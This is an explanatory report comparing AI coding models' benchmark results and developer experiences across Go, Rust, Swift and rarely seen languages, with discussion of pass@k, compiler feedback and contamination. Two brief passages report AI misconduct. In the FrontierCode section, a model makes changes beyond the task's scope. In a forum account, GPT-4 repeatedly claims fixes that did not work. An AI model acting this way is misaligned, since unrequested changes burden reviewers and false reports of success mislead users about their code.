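# How well AI models write code in unfamiliar languages, build systems and infrastructure configuration

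## What the question is and how it is tested

Large language models learn from very large bodies of text to predict what comes next. Some of that text is computer code, and a model that has learned from enough of it can write a program when a user describes a function or a fault in plain words. An early example was OpenAI's Codex of 2021 (the company later reused the name for a coding tool). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codex was trained on 159 GB of Python files from 54 million public repositories, which are project folders with their history, on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code.

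Later models were trained on many languages besides Python, but still mostly on public code, which is far more plentiful for some kinds of code than for others. A lot of working software is of a kind that has few public examples. Some of it is written in languages with small communities, or in a language that one company created and uses only internally. Some of it is not a program in the usual sense. A build system such as Bazel reads files that describe how to turn source code into a working product. Terraform reads files that describe servers, networks and permissions, and then creates them, which engineers call infrastructure as code. The question is how well models do this work and how much that has changed since 2023.

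### How unevenly public code is spread

Counting repositories gives a rough picture of how widely a language is used. *Most popular languages on GitHub as of April 06, 2024* (2024) counts repositories by main language, with a separate count for those that have at least ten stars, GitHub's form of bookmark.

| Language | Typical use | Repositories | With 10 or more stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | general programming | 9.7 million | 349,352 |
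| Go | servers and cloud tools | 1.5 million | 71,198 |
| Swift | apps for Apple devices | 1.3 million | 29,724 |
| Rust | fast, memory-safe programs | 635,000 | 35,879 |
| HCL | Terraform files | 331,000 | 4,153 |
| CMake | building C and C++ programs | 94,000 | 1,823 |
| Starlark | Bazel build files | outside the top 100 | 343 |

The starred projects include about a thousand in Python for every one in Starlark. This ratio overstates the gap for build and configuration files, because a Go project that contains some Bazel files counts as Go. Configuration for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines, is mostly written in YAML, a general data format found in projects of every kind, so it hardly appears in the counts.

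Newer languages have even fewer repositories. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) reports counts from 2 July 2025 of 21.5 million repositories for Python, 155,000 for Haskell, 22,200 for Racket, 2,900 for Gleam and 400 for MoonBit. The Python figure is more than double the one from fifteen months earlier, so the two counts probably used different methods, and only comparisons within one count are informative. A language private to one company would have a count of zero.

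Repositories are a crude proxy for training data, though. R had more repositories than Rust in April 2024 (849,000 against 635,000), but the training mix of *StarCoder* (2023), a code model whose makers published its composition, had 9.1 GB of Rust, 0.3 GB of R and 60.4 GB of Python. In a 40% sample of a more recent corpus, *SWHForest* (2026) lists 17.4 million Java files, 9.5 million Python files, 0.75 million Go files and 0.45 million Rust files. People who assemble training data also choose languages for reasons that have little to do with popularity. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) covers 14 languages. It leaves out Shell, R and Swift because a parser can recover little of how their files connect, and it also leaves out all configuration languages. Nobody outside the companies knows the mix for the strongest commercial models.

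In this report, an unfamiliar language is one with few or no public examples. Scarcity of examples did affect results for models of 2024 and early 2025 working without tools. On one set of hard problems, Giagnorio and colleagues found that four models, including GPT-4o, solved 59–89% in Python and Java, 27–84% in five less common languages, and 0–1% in Gleam and MoonBit. The ranges for common and less common languages overlap considerably, which suggests that scarcity determines the result only when examples are very scarce.

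### What a model can draw on

When a model writes code, the knowledge it needs can come from four places:

- What it learned in training. This is fixed once training ends, and it is where the uneven spread of public code does its damage.
- Documents in the prompt, meaning the text that the model receives along with the request: a language manual, some worked examples, a project's own notes. Many projects now keep notes for exactly this purpose. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 repositories, 29.1% had an instruction file for AI tools, such as AGENTS.md.
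- Feedback from running the code, such as a compiler's error message or a failed test.
- Inspection of the live system: which servers exist, who has access, which version is running. This is the system state, and the files alone do not show it.

Rare languages are hard for models because their training data contains few examples. Build systems are hard because a mistake in a build file may surface only after a long build, in an error message about some other file. Cloud configurations are hard to check by reading, because a file with no errors can still conflict with what already exists in the account.

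One source can partly make up for another. For example, a strict compiler can catch mistakes that a better-trained model would not have made. So it matters a lot how many sources a test lets the model use.

### How a coding test works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Chen and colleagues built one of the best known, HumanEval, to measure Codex. It has 164 Python problems. For each, the model receives the first line of a function and a short description, and writes the rest. The code then runs in a sandbox that keeps it from doing harm. An average of 7.7 hidden tests per problem, which the model does not see, decide whether the answer counts. The pass rate is the share of tasks solved.

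Evaluators run the code instead of comparing it with a reference solution because many different programs do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher on textual similarity to the reference solution than correct ones did.

A benchmark result is only as reliable as the tests behind it. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added stricter tests to HumanEval, and pass rates fell by as much as 19.3% when models had one attempt and 28.9% when they had a hundred. Newer benchmarks are much bigger. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), where a model has to build a whole program from a written specification, the median task has 38 hidden tests and the median reference program is 7,360 lines long. But 103 of its tasks (55%) are in Python, 14 in Go, 8 in Swift and 4 in Rust, so the overall score mostly reflects performance in Python.

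Models answer with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a correct program on one try and a wrong one on the next. Pass@k accounts for this by measuring the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which one attempt by Codex succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten attempts would raise the chance of success to about 0.84 on the second problem and about 0.05 on the third. A hundred attempts would raise it to about 0.39 on the third.

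In practice nobody knows p, and putting an estimate of it into that formula gives a biased result. So Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 answers per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. They then averaged over all problems. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval at k = 1 and 70.2% at k = 100.

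A high pass@100 overstates a model's usefulness, because a user has to pick the right answer out of a hundred and seldom has hidden tests to check them with. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt. When it made a hundred attempts at each problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. Picking the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability solved only 44.5%.

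*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets the same 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which people designed as puzzles or jokes. Problem E04, "Sum Two Integers", is to read two whole numbers from one line and print their sum. The prompt includes a manual for the language and tells the model to act as an expert in it and return only a program. Six hidden tests then check the program. For example, the input "5 7" must give 12, "-50 -25" must give -75, and "999 1" must give 1000. The output must match exactly, and a program that passes five of the six tests scores the same as one that passes none.

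This takes a line or two in Python, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in that language but hardly any in the five esoteric ones. Brainfuck, one of the five, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In the run that Sharma and Chopra print, the model's first Brainfuck program is eleven characters long. It reads two characters, adds their codes and prints the result as one character. On "5 7" the second character is the space, so the program never reads the 7 and gives the wrong answer. In a single-attempt test, where the model writes one answer and cannot run it, this would count as a failure.

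Sharma and Chopra also ran a version with feedback. After each failure, the model received the input, expected output, actual output and any error message for every test, and it could try up to five more times. In the printed run, the second program passes all six tests and the problem counts as solved. The outputs printed for the first program are not the ones that program would produce, so the run illustrates the procedure but is weak evidence of what the model can do. Because the feedback included the expected outputs, the tests were hidden only during the first attempt.

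A coding agent is a model that can read and edit files, run commands, look at the output and try again, for hours if necessary. The software that supplies the tools and runs this loop is the harness; Claude Code and the present-day Codex tool are two examples. An agent can write its own tests, but the hidden tests run only when it has finished. Of the four sources, a model in a single-attempt test has only its training and its prompt. An agent also gets feedback, and can inspect the live system if someone gives it access. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness.

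### GPT-4 in 2023 and the models of December 2026

Much of what people believe about AI and unfamiliar languages goes back to GPT-4, which OpenAI presented in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). It was the strongest model at the time. In this report, "GPT-4-class" means a model of about that ability, which was the frontier in 2023 and 2024.

On short, self-contained exercises, GPT-4 did well on easy problems and poorly on hard ones. In *Unmasking the giant* (2023), its accuracy on questions held back for testing ranged from 75% on easy ones to 0% on some hard ones. *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code* (2024) tested it on 100 tasks from LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview problems. Given five attempts, GPT-4 solved 86% of the easy tasks, 58% of the medium and 15% of the hard. When the researchers fed back the results of running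 the code, it solved all the easy tasks, 86% of the medium and about a third of the hard, and did about equally well across programming languages. It also solved every task published before its training data ended in September 2021 and a much smaller share of later ones, as would be expected if its training data included the older tasks.

The leading public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Google's Gemini 4. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for that model, a table compares them on two tests of agents doing software work:

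| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | 61.2% |

Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to work on loosely defined engineering problems for days, across several repositories, testing its work as it goes. These percentages are not comparable with GPT-4's on LeetCode because the tasks have grown as the models have improved.

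Users' reports, such as these two about GPT-4, are harder to date. Changelog's *GPT-4 is phenomenal at code* describes the experience of Sualeh Asif, from the AI code editor Control, whose team saw the model turn a piece of Python into unusual C++ that was correct on the first try. For the post *Software reasoning in GPT-4*, a blogger invented AltScript, a version of JavaScript with odd changes, such as numbering list positions 1, 3, 5 and so on. The blogger asked GPT-4 for a function to copy a list, and called the results "dismal".

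Both reports can be true. Python and C++ are among the most common languages in public code, whereas AltScript had no public code and could not be run, so the model had only its training and a two-sentence description. The verdict on AltScript also came from reading the answers, without tests. The model's first function stops about halfway through the list. The second, written after a hint, looks correct by AltScript's rules, but its explanation describes a different loop.

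Neither page shows a date. The name GPT-4 rules out dates before March 2023, but it doesn't show which version was used or what tools it had. An undated complaint that "ChatGPT can't write Terraform" names no specific model, so it could concern any model from late 2022 to the present. OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times, so nobody can repeat the attempt.

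## Go and Rust: fixing bugs in established projects

Go and Rust are only mildly unfamiliar to models. Google released Go in 2009 and Rust reached its first stable version in 2015, so models have had hundreds of thousands of public projects in each to learn from. If models do much worse in Go or Rust than in Python, a shortage of training data alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

### Small exercises in 2022

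The first broad comparison between languages, *MultiPL-E* (Cassano et al., 2022), used short exercises. It used small translators to turn Python benchmarks, including HumanEval, into benchmarks in 18 other languages. The translators convert the first line of each function, the examples in its description and the hidden tests, but not the solution. For example, if a Python test passes the list 1, 2, 3 to a function and expects 6, the Rust version passes a vector and the Go version passes a slice, the nearest equivalents of a Python list. The model then writes the function in the new language, and the translated tests run on it. Because every language gets the same problems, the scores are much easier to compare than scores on separate sets of tasks.

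Cassano and colleagues tested Codex and two other models. Codex did at least as well in several languages, including JavaScript, as it did in Python. Scores tended to be higher in more popular languages, but the relationship was loose.

However, these exercises leave out most of what makes Go and Rust distinctive. A function of a few lines rarely has to fit into existing code, manage memory across several files or run tasks concurrently.

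### Real repositories in 2025

Later benchmarks use bugs from real projects, and most follow the design of SWE-bench, which covers only Python. Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and the pull request (a proposed code change) that resolved it. The evaluators restore the project to its state before the change and give an agent the issue and the old code. They then run the tests from the original pull request. Tests that failed before the change must now pass, which shows that the agent resolved the issue, and tests that passed before must still pass, which shows that it broke nothing else.

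In *Multi-SWE-bench*, Zan, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to seven more languages, including Go and Rust. They chose projects, collected suitable pull requests, and built a working environment for each one. They then ran the tests on the old code, on the old code with the new tests added, and on the repaired code, and dropped tasks where the results did not show a clean fix. Next, 68 human annotators checked the tasks and estimated how long an engineer would need for each. Easy tasks would take up to 15 minutes, medium ones up to an hour, and hard ones longer. This produced 1,632 tasks, and the published benchmark adds 500 in Python, for a total of 2,132.

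At about the same time, Kabir Khandpur, working with the SWE-bench team, built the smaller SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages, including 42 tasks in Go and 43 in Rust. Both projects tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest coding models of early 2025, though in different harnesses.

| Language | *Multi-SWE-bench*, MopenHands harness | SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-agent harness |
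|---|---|---|
| Python | 52.2% of 500 tasks | 63% (on a separate set of 500) |
| Rust | 15.9% of 239 tasks | 58.1% of 43 tasks |
| Go | 7.5% of 428 tasks | 31.0% of 42 tasks |

These results are for a 2025 model, so they are weak evidence of what models can do now. They are still worth examining because people often quote them as evidence that models are bad at Go or Rust.

The same model's solve rate on Go and Rust tasks was about four times as high in one benchmark as in the other. The harness probably accounts for only part of this. The Python tasks in both columns come from SWE-bench Verified, which human engineers had checked for solvability, and scores on those tasks differed by only 11 points between the two harnesses. Most of the difference in Go and Rust must come from which bugs the evaluators picked, or from how well each harness worked with languages other than Python.

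The choice of projects matters a lot for Go. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, 397 of the 428 Go tasks come from a single repository, so the 7.5% is close to being a score on one project. In SWE-bench Multilingual, a third of the Go tasks come from Caddy, a web server, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 2 of those 14. On the remaining Go tasks it solved 11 of 28, or 39%. Rust had a lucky project as well as an unlucky one: the model solved all five tasks from Nushell, a command-line shell, and two of seven from Ruff, a tool that checks Python code. (One of the Go projects is Terraform itself. Repairing that program is ordinary Go work, and quite different from writing the configuration files that it reads.)

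Models did better in Rust than in Go on both benchmarks. This is the reverse of what you would expect from repository counts, since Go had more than twice as many. The length of the fixes doesn't explain Rust's lead either. Kabir Khandpur used the number of lines in the original fix as a rough measure of difficulty and found that Rust fixes were longer on average than those in the other languages, yet Rust had the highest pass rate.

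The gap between Python and everything else has several possible causes, and these tests cannot separate them:

- The Python tasks went through a different selection process, so they may simply be easier.
- Many open-source harnesses of the time had support for Python built in. Some located a bug with a parser that could read only Python.
- The models had seen much more Python.

Khandpur leans towards the model as the limiting factor, at least for SWE-agent. The agent took similar types of action, in similar proportions, on the tasks it solved and those it failed, which would be surprising if clumsy tools were holding it back. This is fairly weak evidence, since a harness can give a model poor information without changing which commands it runs.

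### From 43% to 96.6%

SWE-bench Multilingual is the more useful of the two for following progress, because AI companies kept reporting scores on it.

| Model | Score | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% | 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4% | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.6% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 96.6% | November 2026 |

The three July scores are from the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. LLM Reference lists the November score on its *SWE-bench Multilingual* leaderboard and credits it to the system card for Fable 5.2. The companies' figures are averages over five trials with the model at its highest effort setting. Khandpur's 2025 run had a limit of $2.50, so some of the rise probably reflects more spending per task, though spending is unlikely to explain most of it.

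The gap between multilingual and Python scores has shrunk too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20 points lower on the multilingual tasks than on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Opus 5 scored 6.5 points lower (89.5% against 96.0%). But Opus 5's failure rate was 2.6 times as high on the multilingual tasks as on the Python ones, compared with 1.5 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 5 failed so few tasks that a handful of unusually hard or badly specified ones could produce that ratio.

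Neither the July nor the November figures include separate scores for Go and Rust, but the overall score limits how low those could be. A model that solves 96.6% of 300 tasks fails about ten. If all ten were in Go, the model would still have solved 76% of the Go tasks, compared with 31% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If all ten were in Rust, it would also have solved 76% of the Rust tasks, compared with 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The failures are very unlikely to all be in one language, so the true scores are probably well above 76%. The same calculation gives almost no information about Opus 5's Go score, because it failed about 31 tasks, enough to cover three quarters of the Go set.

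So the large Go deficit of 2025 has disappeared for this kind of bug. There are a few reasons to be cautious about generalizing this.

The median fix in SWE-bench Multilingual changes 10 lines, and 95% of fixes change 110 or fewer. The selection favours issues with a clear description and tests that accept any valid solution. About 30% of the candidate repositories dropped out because they would not build locally or took too long to build or test, which removed some of the projects that are most awkward to work on. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scores 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro, which has larger changes spread over several files.

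Contamination may also affect the results, because every fix in the set has been public since 2025 or earlier and a model trained in 2026 may have read some of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed little sign of this. It solved 42% of the tasks from 2021 and before and 44% of those from 2025, though only 16 tasks were from 2025. The newest models cannot be checked this way, because all the tasks predate their training.

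SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues, is designed to avoid the problem. According to 0dev's *SWE-rebench Benchmark Releases Multilingual Update for Software Engineering Tasks*, it now covers Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript as well as Python, and GLM-5.2, the best of several open-weight models (which anyone can download), solved 62.9% of the tasks. That figure combines all the languages and doesn't include the strongest commercial models, so it can't be compared directly with the 96.6%. It does suggest that models still fail some recent tasks.

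Results also depend on the model. In October 2026 LLM Reference listed two small IBM models at 41.9% and 30.8%, around or below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score a year and a half earlier. Someone who tries a small model on a laptop today may run into much the same problems that people complained about in 2025.

It is also easier to pass the tests than to write a change that a project's maintainers would accept. FrontierCode, a benchmark by the AI company Cognition, also grades code quality, on tasks written by project maintainers. Opus 5 scored 53.4% on its main set. Anthropic found that the model's score fell at the highest effort settings because it made improvements nobody had asked for. A short instruction to stay within the scope of the task restored the score on most of these tasks. These extra changes are a nuisance for reviewers, but they have nothing to do with the programming language.

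### What the Rust compiler catches

A compiler checks source code and translates it into a program that a computer can run. Rust's compiler is unusually strict about memory. Each value has one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the value when its owner goes away. Other parts of the program may borrow the value temporarily, but they may not use it after it has been freed.

This short program breaks the rule. It greets each person on a list and then prints the number of names:

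```rust
fn main() {
    let names = vec![String::from("Ada"), String::from("Grace")];
    for name in names {
        println!("Hello, {name}");
    }
    println!("{} names", names.len());
}
```

The equivalent Python would work. In Rust, the loop on line 3 takes ownership of the list and discards each name once it has printed the greeting. By line 6 there is no list left to count. The compiler refuses to build the program and prints an error, shortened here:

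```
error[E0382]: borrow of moved value: `names`
3 |     for name in names {
  |                 ----- `names` moved due to this implicit call to `.into_iter()`
6 |     println!("{} names", names.len());
  |                          ^^^^^ value borrowed here after move
help: consider iterating over a slice of the `Vec<String>`'s content
3 |     for name in &names {
```

The repair is one character. Writing `&names` makes the loop borrow the list, and the list survives to be counted.

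This program scores zero in a single-attempt test. Its logic may be correct, but one missing ampersand stops it from compiling, so none of the hidden tests run. An agent that can run the compiler gets the message above within seconds. The message gives the line that causes the error, the line where it appears and a suggested fix, which is more than most failed tests provide. A strict compiler can therefore raise a model's score when the model can use its error messages, even though it lowers the score in single-attempt tests.

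That may be why models did better in Rust than in Go in both 2025 benchmarks, where they worked as agents, but this is a guess. Testing it would require running one model on the same Rust tasks with and without access to the compiler, then doing the same for Go. The closest evidence is that GPT-4 did better on LeetCode problems once it got feedback, but that experiment did not single out Rust.

The compiler checks that the program handles memory safely, but not whether the greeting should have been "Hello". Its error messages can also lead an agent to a poor repair. Copying the entire list before the loop would also clear the error but waste memory, and an agent trying only to remove the error might well do this. Some ownership errors have no local repair because the program's design shares data in a way that Rust forbids. The agent then has to reorganise several files, and an error message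 about one line is little help.

### What the Go compiler lets through

Go is small by design, with 25 keywords, and its standard tool gofmt formats everyone's code the same way. Libraries change slowly and old programs generally keep working. These traits should make Go easier for models to write, since there are fewer ways to express the same thing and old examples stay valid for longer. The compiler is also fast and rejects some careless mistakes, such as unused variables.

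It does not check that parts of a program running at the same time cooperate safely, however. Go makes it very easy to start such parts, called goroutines, by putting the word `go` in front of a function call. This fragment tries to add up some numbers, with a goroutine for each:

```go
total := 0
for _, n := range numbers {
    go func() { total += n }()
}
fmt.Println(total)
```

The code compiles without a warning but has two faults. The program prints the total without waiting for the goroutines to finish, so it will often print 0, which a test would usually catch. The second is harder to see. Adding to `total` means reading it, adding a number and writing the result back, so if two goroutines read the old value at the same moment, one of the additions is lost.

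An agent that runs this code, sees a 0 and adds a line to wait for the goroutines has fixed only the first fault. The program now prints the right answer nearly every time, so hidden tests will probably pass, but it can still lose additions, and this may show up months later on a busy server. Go's race detector reports unsafe sharing when a test exercises the code in question, but the agent or the person who set up the project has to turn it on. The equivalent program would not compile in safe Rust, because Rust's ownership rules also cover sharing between threads.

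The fragment's behaviour also depends on the version of Go. Before version 1.22, released in February 2024, all the goroutines in such a loop shared a single `n` and could all see its last value. Much of the older public code therefore includes an extra line that copies `n`. A model that has learned to add this line does no harm in new projects. A model that leaves it out does more harm if the project's settings still select the older behaviour, because the code compiles but gives wrong sums.

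Bugs like these are a reason to be somewhat skeptical of Go pass rates, even high ones, because a benchmark can detect a concurrency fault only if its tests happen to trigger it.

### What programmers reported

In June 2025, a few months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher and developer who works mostly in Go, argued in the essay *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* that models write Go extremely well. Ptacek credited Go's moderate type checking, large standard library and culture of repeating the same idioms, and sympathized with people who found that models weren't working for them in Rust. Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask and has long experience with Rust, compared how agents handled different languages in Ronacher's own work. In *Agentic Coding Recommendations*, published the same month, Ronacher recommended Go for new server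 projects, partly because its tests are quick to rerun and its libraries change little.

Both preferred Go to Rust for work with AI, but Rust scored higher than Go on both benchmarks from the same year. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Ronacher's advice is for people starting a project, who can choose its structure and correct the agent as it goes. The benchmarks give an agent a bug report from somebody else's project and no one to ask. Pass rates also leave out waiting time. Rust is slow to compile, so an agent that needs ten rounds of compiler errors may reach the right answer but take longer than the user is willing to wait, and a benchmark would still count that as a success.

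Some of their reasons will hold up longer than others. Go's slow-changing libraries and quick tests help a stronger model as much as a weaker one. The frustration with Rust that Ptacek sympathised with was a reaction to the models of mid-2025, and a late-2026 model like Fable 5.2 gives very little cause for it on the small, well-described bugs in SWE-bench Multilingual.

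## Swift: a widely used language that most benchmarks leave out

Apple introduced Swift in 2014, and it is now the main language for iPhone and Mac apps. In April 2024 GitHub had nearly as many Swift repositories as Go ones. But the two benchmarks that supplied most of the evidence on Go and Rust, SWE-bench's multilingual set and *Multi-SWE-bench*, have no Swift tasks. *SwiftEval*, a project page from the Ukrainian Mac software maker MacPaw, counts 35 popular coding benchmarks published between 2018 and 2025, of which 32 cover Python, 12 cover Java and 3 cover Swift. Most of the evidence about Swift therefore comes from what users say.

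### Why Swift is hard to test

SWE-bench runs each task in a container, an isolated Linux system that a server can start in seconds and then delete. Swift works on Linux, but SwiftUI, Apple's framework for building interfaces, does not, and neither do most of the other frameworks that apps depend on. Building an app takes Xcode, Apple's development program, which runs only on Macs and usually needs a fairly recent version of macOS. The June 2026 test version needs macOS 26.4 or later, according to *Xcode 27 Announced* (2026). An evaluator running hundreds of app-building tasks therefore needs many Macs.

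Someone also has to look at the running app. A hidden test can easily check that a sum is 12, but a test that detects a label cut off at the edge of the screen is much harder to write. The code of most commercial apps is also private, so evaluators can't collect their bug reports and fixes from GitHub.

*E2E-SWE*, a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from a specification, avoids these problems by leaving out apps. Its 8 Swift tasks run in containers without network access, so they are presumably libraries and command-line tools. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 5, solved 67.7% of all 186 tasks, but we can infer almost nothing about its Swift ability from that score. Swift tasks make up only 4% of the total, so the difference between solving all of them and solving none is about four points.

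### Short exercises

*MultiPL-E*, the set of translated Python exercises, has a Swift version. *SwiftEval* (Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova, 2025) found eight problems in it that no model had ever solved. The benchmark itself caused some of the failures. One problem asks for a number rounded to the nearest integer. Python rounds 8.5 to 8, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, while Swift rounds it to 9. The translated test expected Python's answer, so a natural Swift solution failed.

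About 10% of the problems in a second translated set had faults involving tuples, Swift's fixed-size groups of values. One required the model to turn a list of any length into a tuple, which is impossible. In *HumanEval-XL*, another translated benchmark, 27% of the problems gave the input a type so general that the compiler could not determine whether it held numbers or text.

Petrukha and colleagues wrote 28 new problems by hand instead. In one, the model has to write a stack (a list where the last item added is the first to come out) that works for any type of value. The tests check that it returns the right item and that an empty stack returns Swift's value for "nothing". The researchers tested 44 models, which each made 20 independent attempts per problem and could not run their code. The table compares some of the results with the same models' scores on HumanEval.

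| Model | HumanEval (Python) | *SwiftEval* (Swift) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder Instruct, 32B | 92.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder Instruct, 7B | 88.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek Coder Instruct, 6.7B | 78.6% | 17.5% |

The OpenAI models did about as well in Swift as in Python, while small open-weight models did far worse in Swift. It's hard to say how much of the drop is due to the language, because the two sets contain different problems. HumanEval is also so well known that many models have probably trained on parts of it, which would inflate the scores in the first column. The reported margin of error, ±2.6 points for GPT-4o, seems to cover only random variation between attempts. The Swift set has 28 problems, so each is worth 3.6 points, and a different choice of problems could easily have changed the ranking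 at the top.

Of the 14,671 answers that failed, 12,518 did not compile, and a coding agent can often repair that kind of failure.

None of this covers interface code, for which examples are scarcer. *Apple LLM Generating SwiftUI* (2025), a post on Michael Tsai's blog for Mac developers, quotes an Apple research paper, *UICoder*, which reports that interface code sometimes made up less than one percent of the examples in code datasets. The Apple researchers had an open model, StarChat-Beta, write many SwiftUI programs, and used automated feedback to train it further. According to a reader of Tsai's post, the share of programs that failed to compile fell from 97% to 18–25% after the training.

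### A test on a private iPhone app

The most ambitious test so far, *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses 50 tasks from the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network with over 300 million monthly users. The app has about 500,000 lines of Swift and Objective-C, Apple's older language. For each task, an agent received a written description of a new feature, usually with a design drawing, and had to implement it. The researchers tested 22 combinations of agent and model, with models from late 2025 such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

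The best combinations of model and agent completed 6 of the 50 tasks (12%). Claude Opus 4.5 completed six in the code editor Cursor but only one in OpenCode, an open-source agent. Agents had an 18% success rate on tasks that touched one or two files and a 2% success rate on tasks that touched seven or more.

These poor results are hard to interpret because the tests never build or run the app. They search the text of the agent's changes for signs of a correct solution, such as removing an old limit or adding a setting in the right place. In one task, the agent has to raise the number of custom emoji a user can save from 300 to 999 and let the company's servers control the limit. A change that does not compile could pass these tests, and a good solution with an unexpected structure could fail.

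The most common failure, at 54%, was a missing feature flag, a switch that lets a company turn on a new feature for some users first. An agent could therefore build a working feature and still fail. That is fair if the company requires flags, but breaking a company rule has little to do with Swift. The low score probably does show that agents of late 2025 could not deliver finished features in a large private app unaided, but it is probably weak evidence of how well they wrote Swift.

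Android is easier to test because its development tools run on Linux, and more recent results are available for it. In the September 2026 version of Google's Android benchmark, on Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, GPT-6 Astra working in Codex solved 28.0% of 30 tasks (margin of error 13.3% to 42.0%). Its average completion rate, which measures how close each run came to a full solution, was 82.2%. *MobileDev-Bench*, by Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues, contains 407 bugs from apps for Android and two cross-platform toolkits. The strongest models fixed only 3–4% of them when software selected the relevant code for the model. The average fix changes 335 lines across 13 files, compared with a median of 10 lines in SWE-bench Multilingual. Large changes to apps seem to be hard for models on any platform, so part of Swift's bad reputation may come from the difficulty of app development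 rather than from the language.

### What developers reported

A typical account from the GPT-4 period comes from spxneo, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, in the thread *Do you use ChatGPT to generate code?* The page shows no date, but the thread is probably from April or May 2024, because the replies mention Llama 3, released in April, but not GPT-4o, released in May. spxneo knew no Swift and spent about a week building an iPhone app with GPT-4. The code ran after several rounds of prompts, but then it hit an edge case. GPT-4 repeatedly reported fixes that didn't work, until spxneo read the code and found the fault. Another user in the thread found ChatGPT very helpful with Swift about half the time, and said that otherwise it made up Apple functions.

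ChatGPT could not compile Swift in 2024, so users had to copy every error message back to it by hand. Coding agents removed that step in 2025. In the middle of that year, Dave Verwer, who writes the newsletter *iOS Dev Weekly*, pointed readers to a post by the developer Aleksandar Vacić, who had previously called chatbots "bullshit generators" but was now happily paying $200 a month for one. Opinions were more measured in a 2025 discussion on Swift's official forum, *Using large language models (LLMs) for Swift programming*. One participant found that models handled established Swift well but expected errors with recent features. Another reported that Claude Code became much more productive once it could compile the project and run its tests.

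The most detailed account is by Matt Gallagher, an experienced Swift programmer, in Cocoa with Love's *LLMs twelve months later*, from the end of December 2025. Gallagher gave several models the same prompt for a Mac app that synthesizes the sound of rain, allowed 15 minutes to repair each result, and scored it out of ten:

- GPT-4o got 2. Xcode showed 21 errors, and some of the most important functions contained only a comment.
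- GPT-5.2 got 7, Gemini 3 got 8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 9. Sonnet's only compile error was a missing import line, though its window did not fit on the screen and its stop button left the background noise running.
- Models small enough to run on a laptop mostly got 1. The best got 6.

In the comments on Tsai's post, other Mac developers objected that the models had no compiler and that the prompt did not say which version of macOS to write for. Peter Steinberger, who writes apps in SwiftUI and had written no code by hand since about May, argued that a model with build tools would have corrected the compile errors. The developer of Backdrop, a Mac app that was 80% AI-written, had stopped checking the code line by line months earlier. Another commenter had not yet seen an AI-built app that was more than a toy.

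Gallagher deliberately tested the models without tools, and the article says that agents can do much more. So the two sides mostly agree that at the end of 2025, a first draft from a strong model needed a few repairs, which an agent could usually make. Two weeks later, Gallagher's team was using AI for about half of its programming tasks, and a later note calls the original verdict "far too pessimistic".

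Compiling is still a weak check. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* describes an agent that wrote functions for a Swift Mac app that required an access token, even though the token could be missing. The code compiled, and the mistake became apparent only at a later step, when the app had to handle a missing token.

Reports from 2026 are mostly favourable. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, built several Mac apps in SwiftUI by prompting and was very happy with the results. In *Really happy with Xcode 27 Beta 1 + Claude Agent results*, a June post on Apple's forum, a developer found Claude better at SwiftUI inside Xcode than in Claude Code, though it used up tokens at an alarming rate. Amplifying's *Swift Coding Agents* counts 168,000 pull requests carrying an agent's mark in public Swift repositories in a month ending in October 2026, or 42.6% of the total.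 The count shows that people find agents worth using, but it doesn't measure the quality of the code.

### Outdated interfaces

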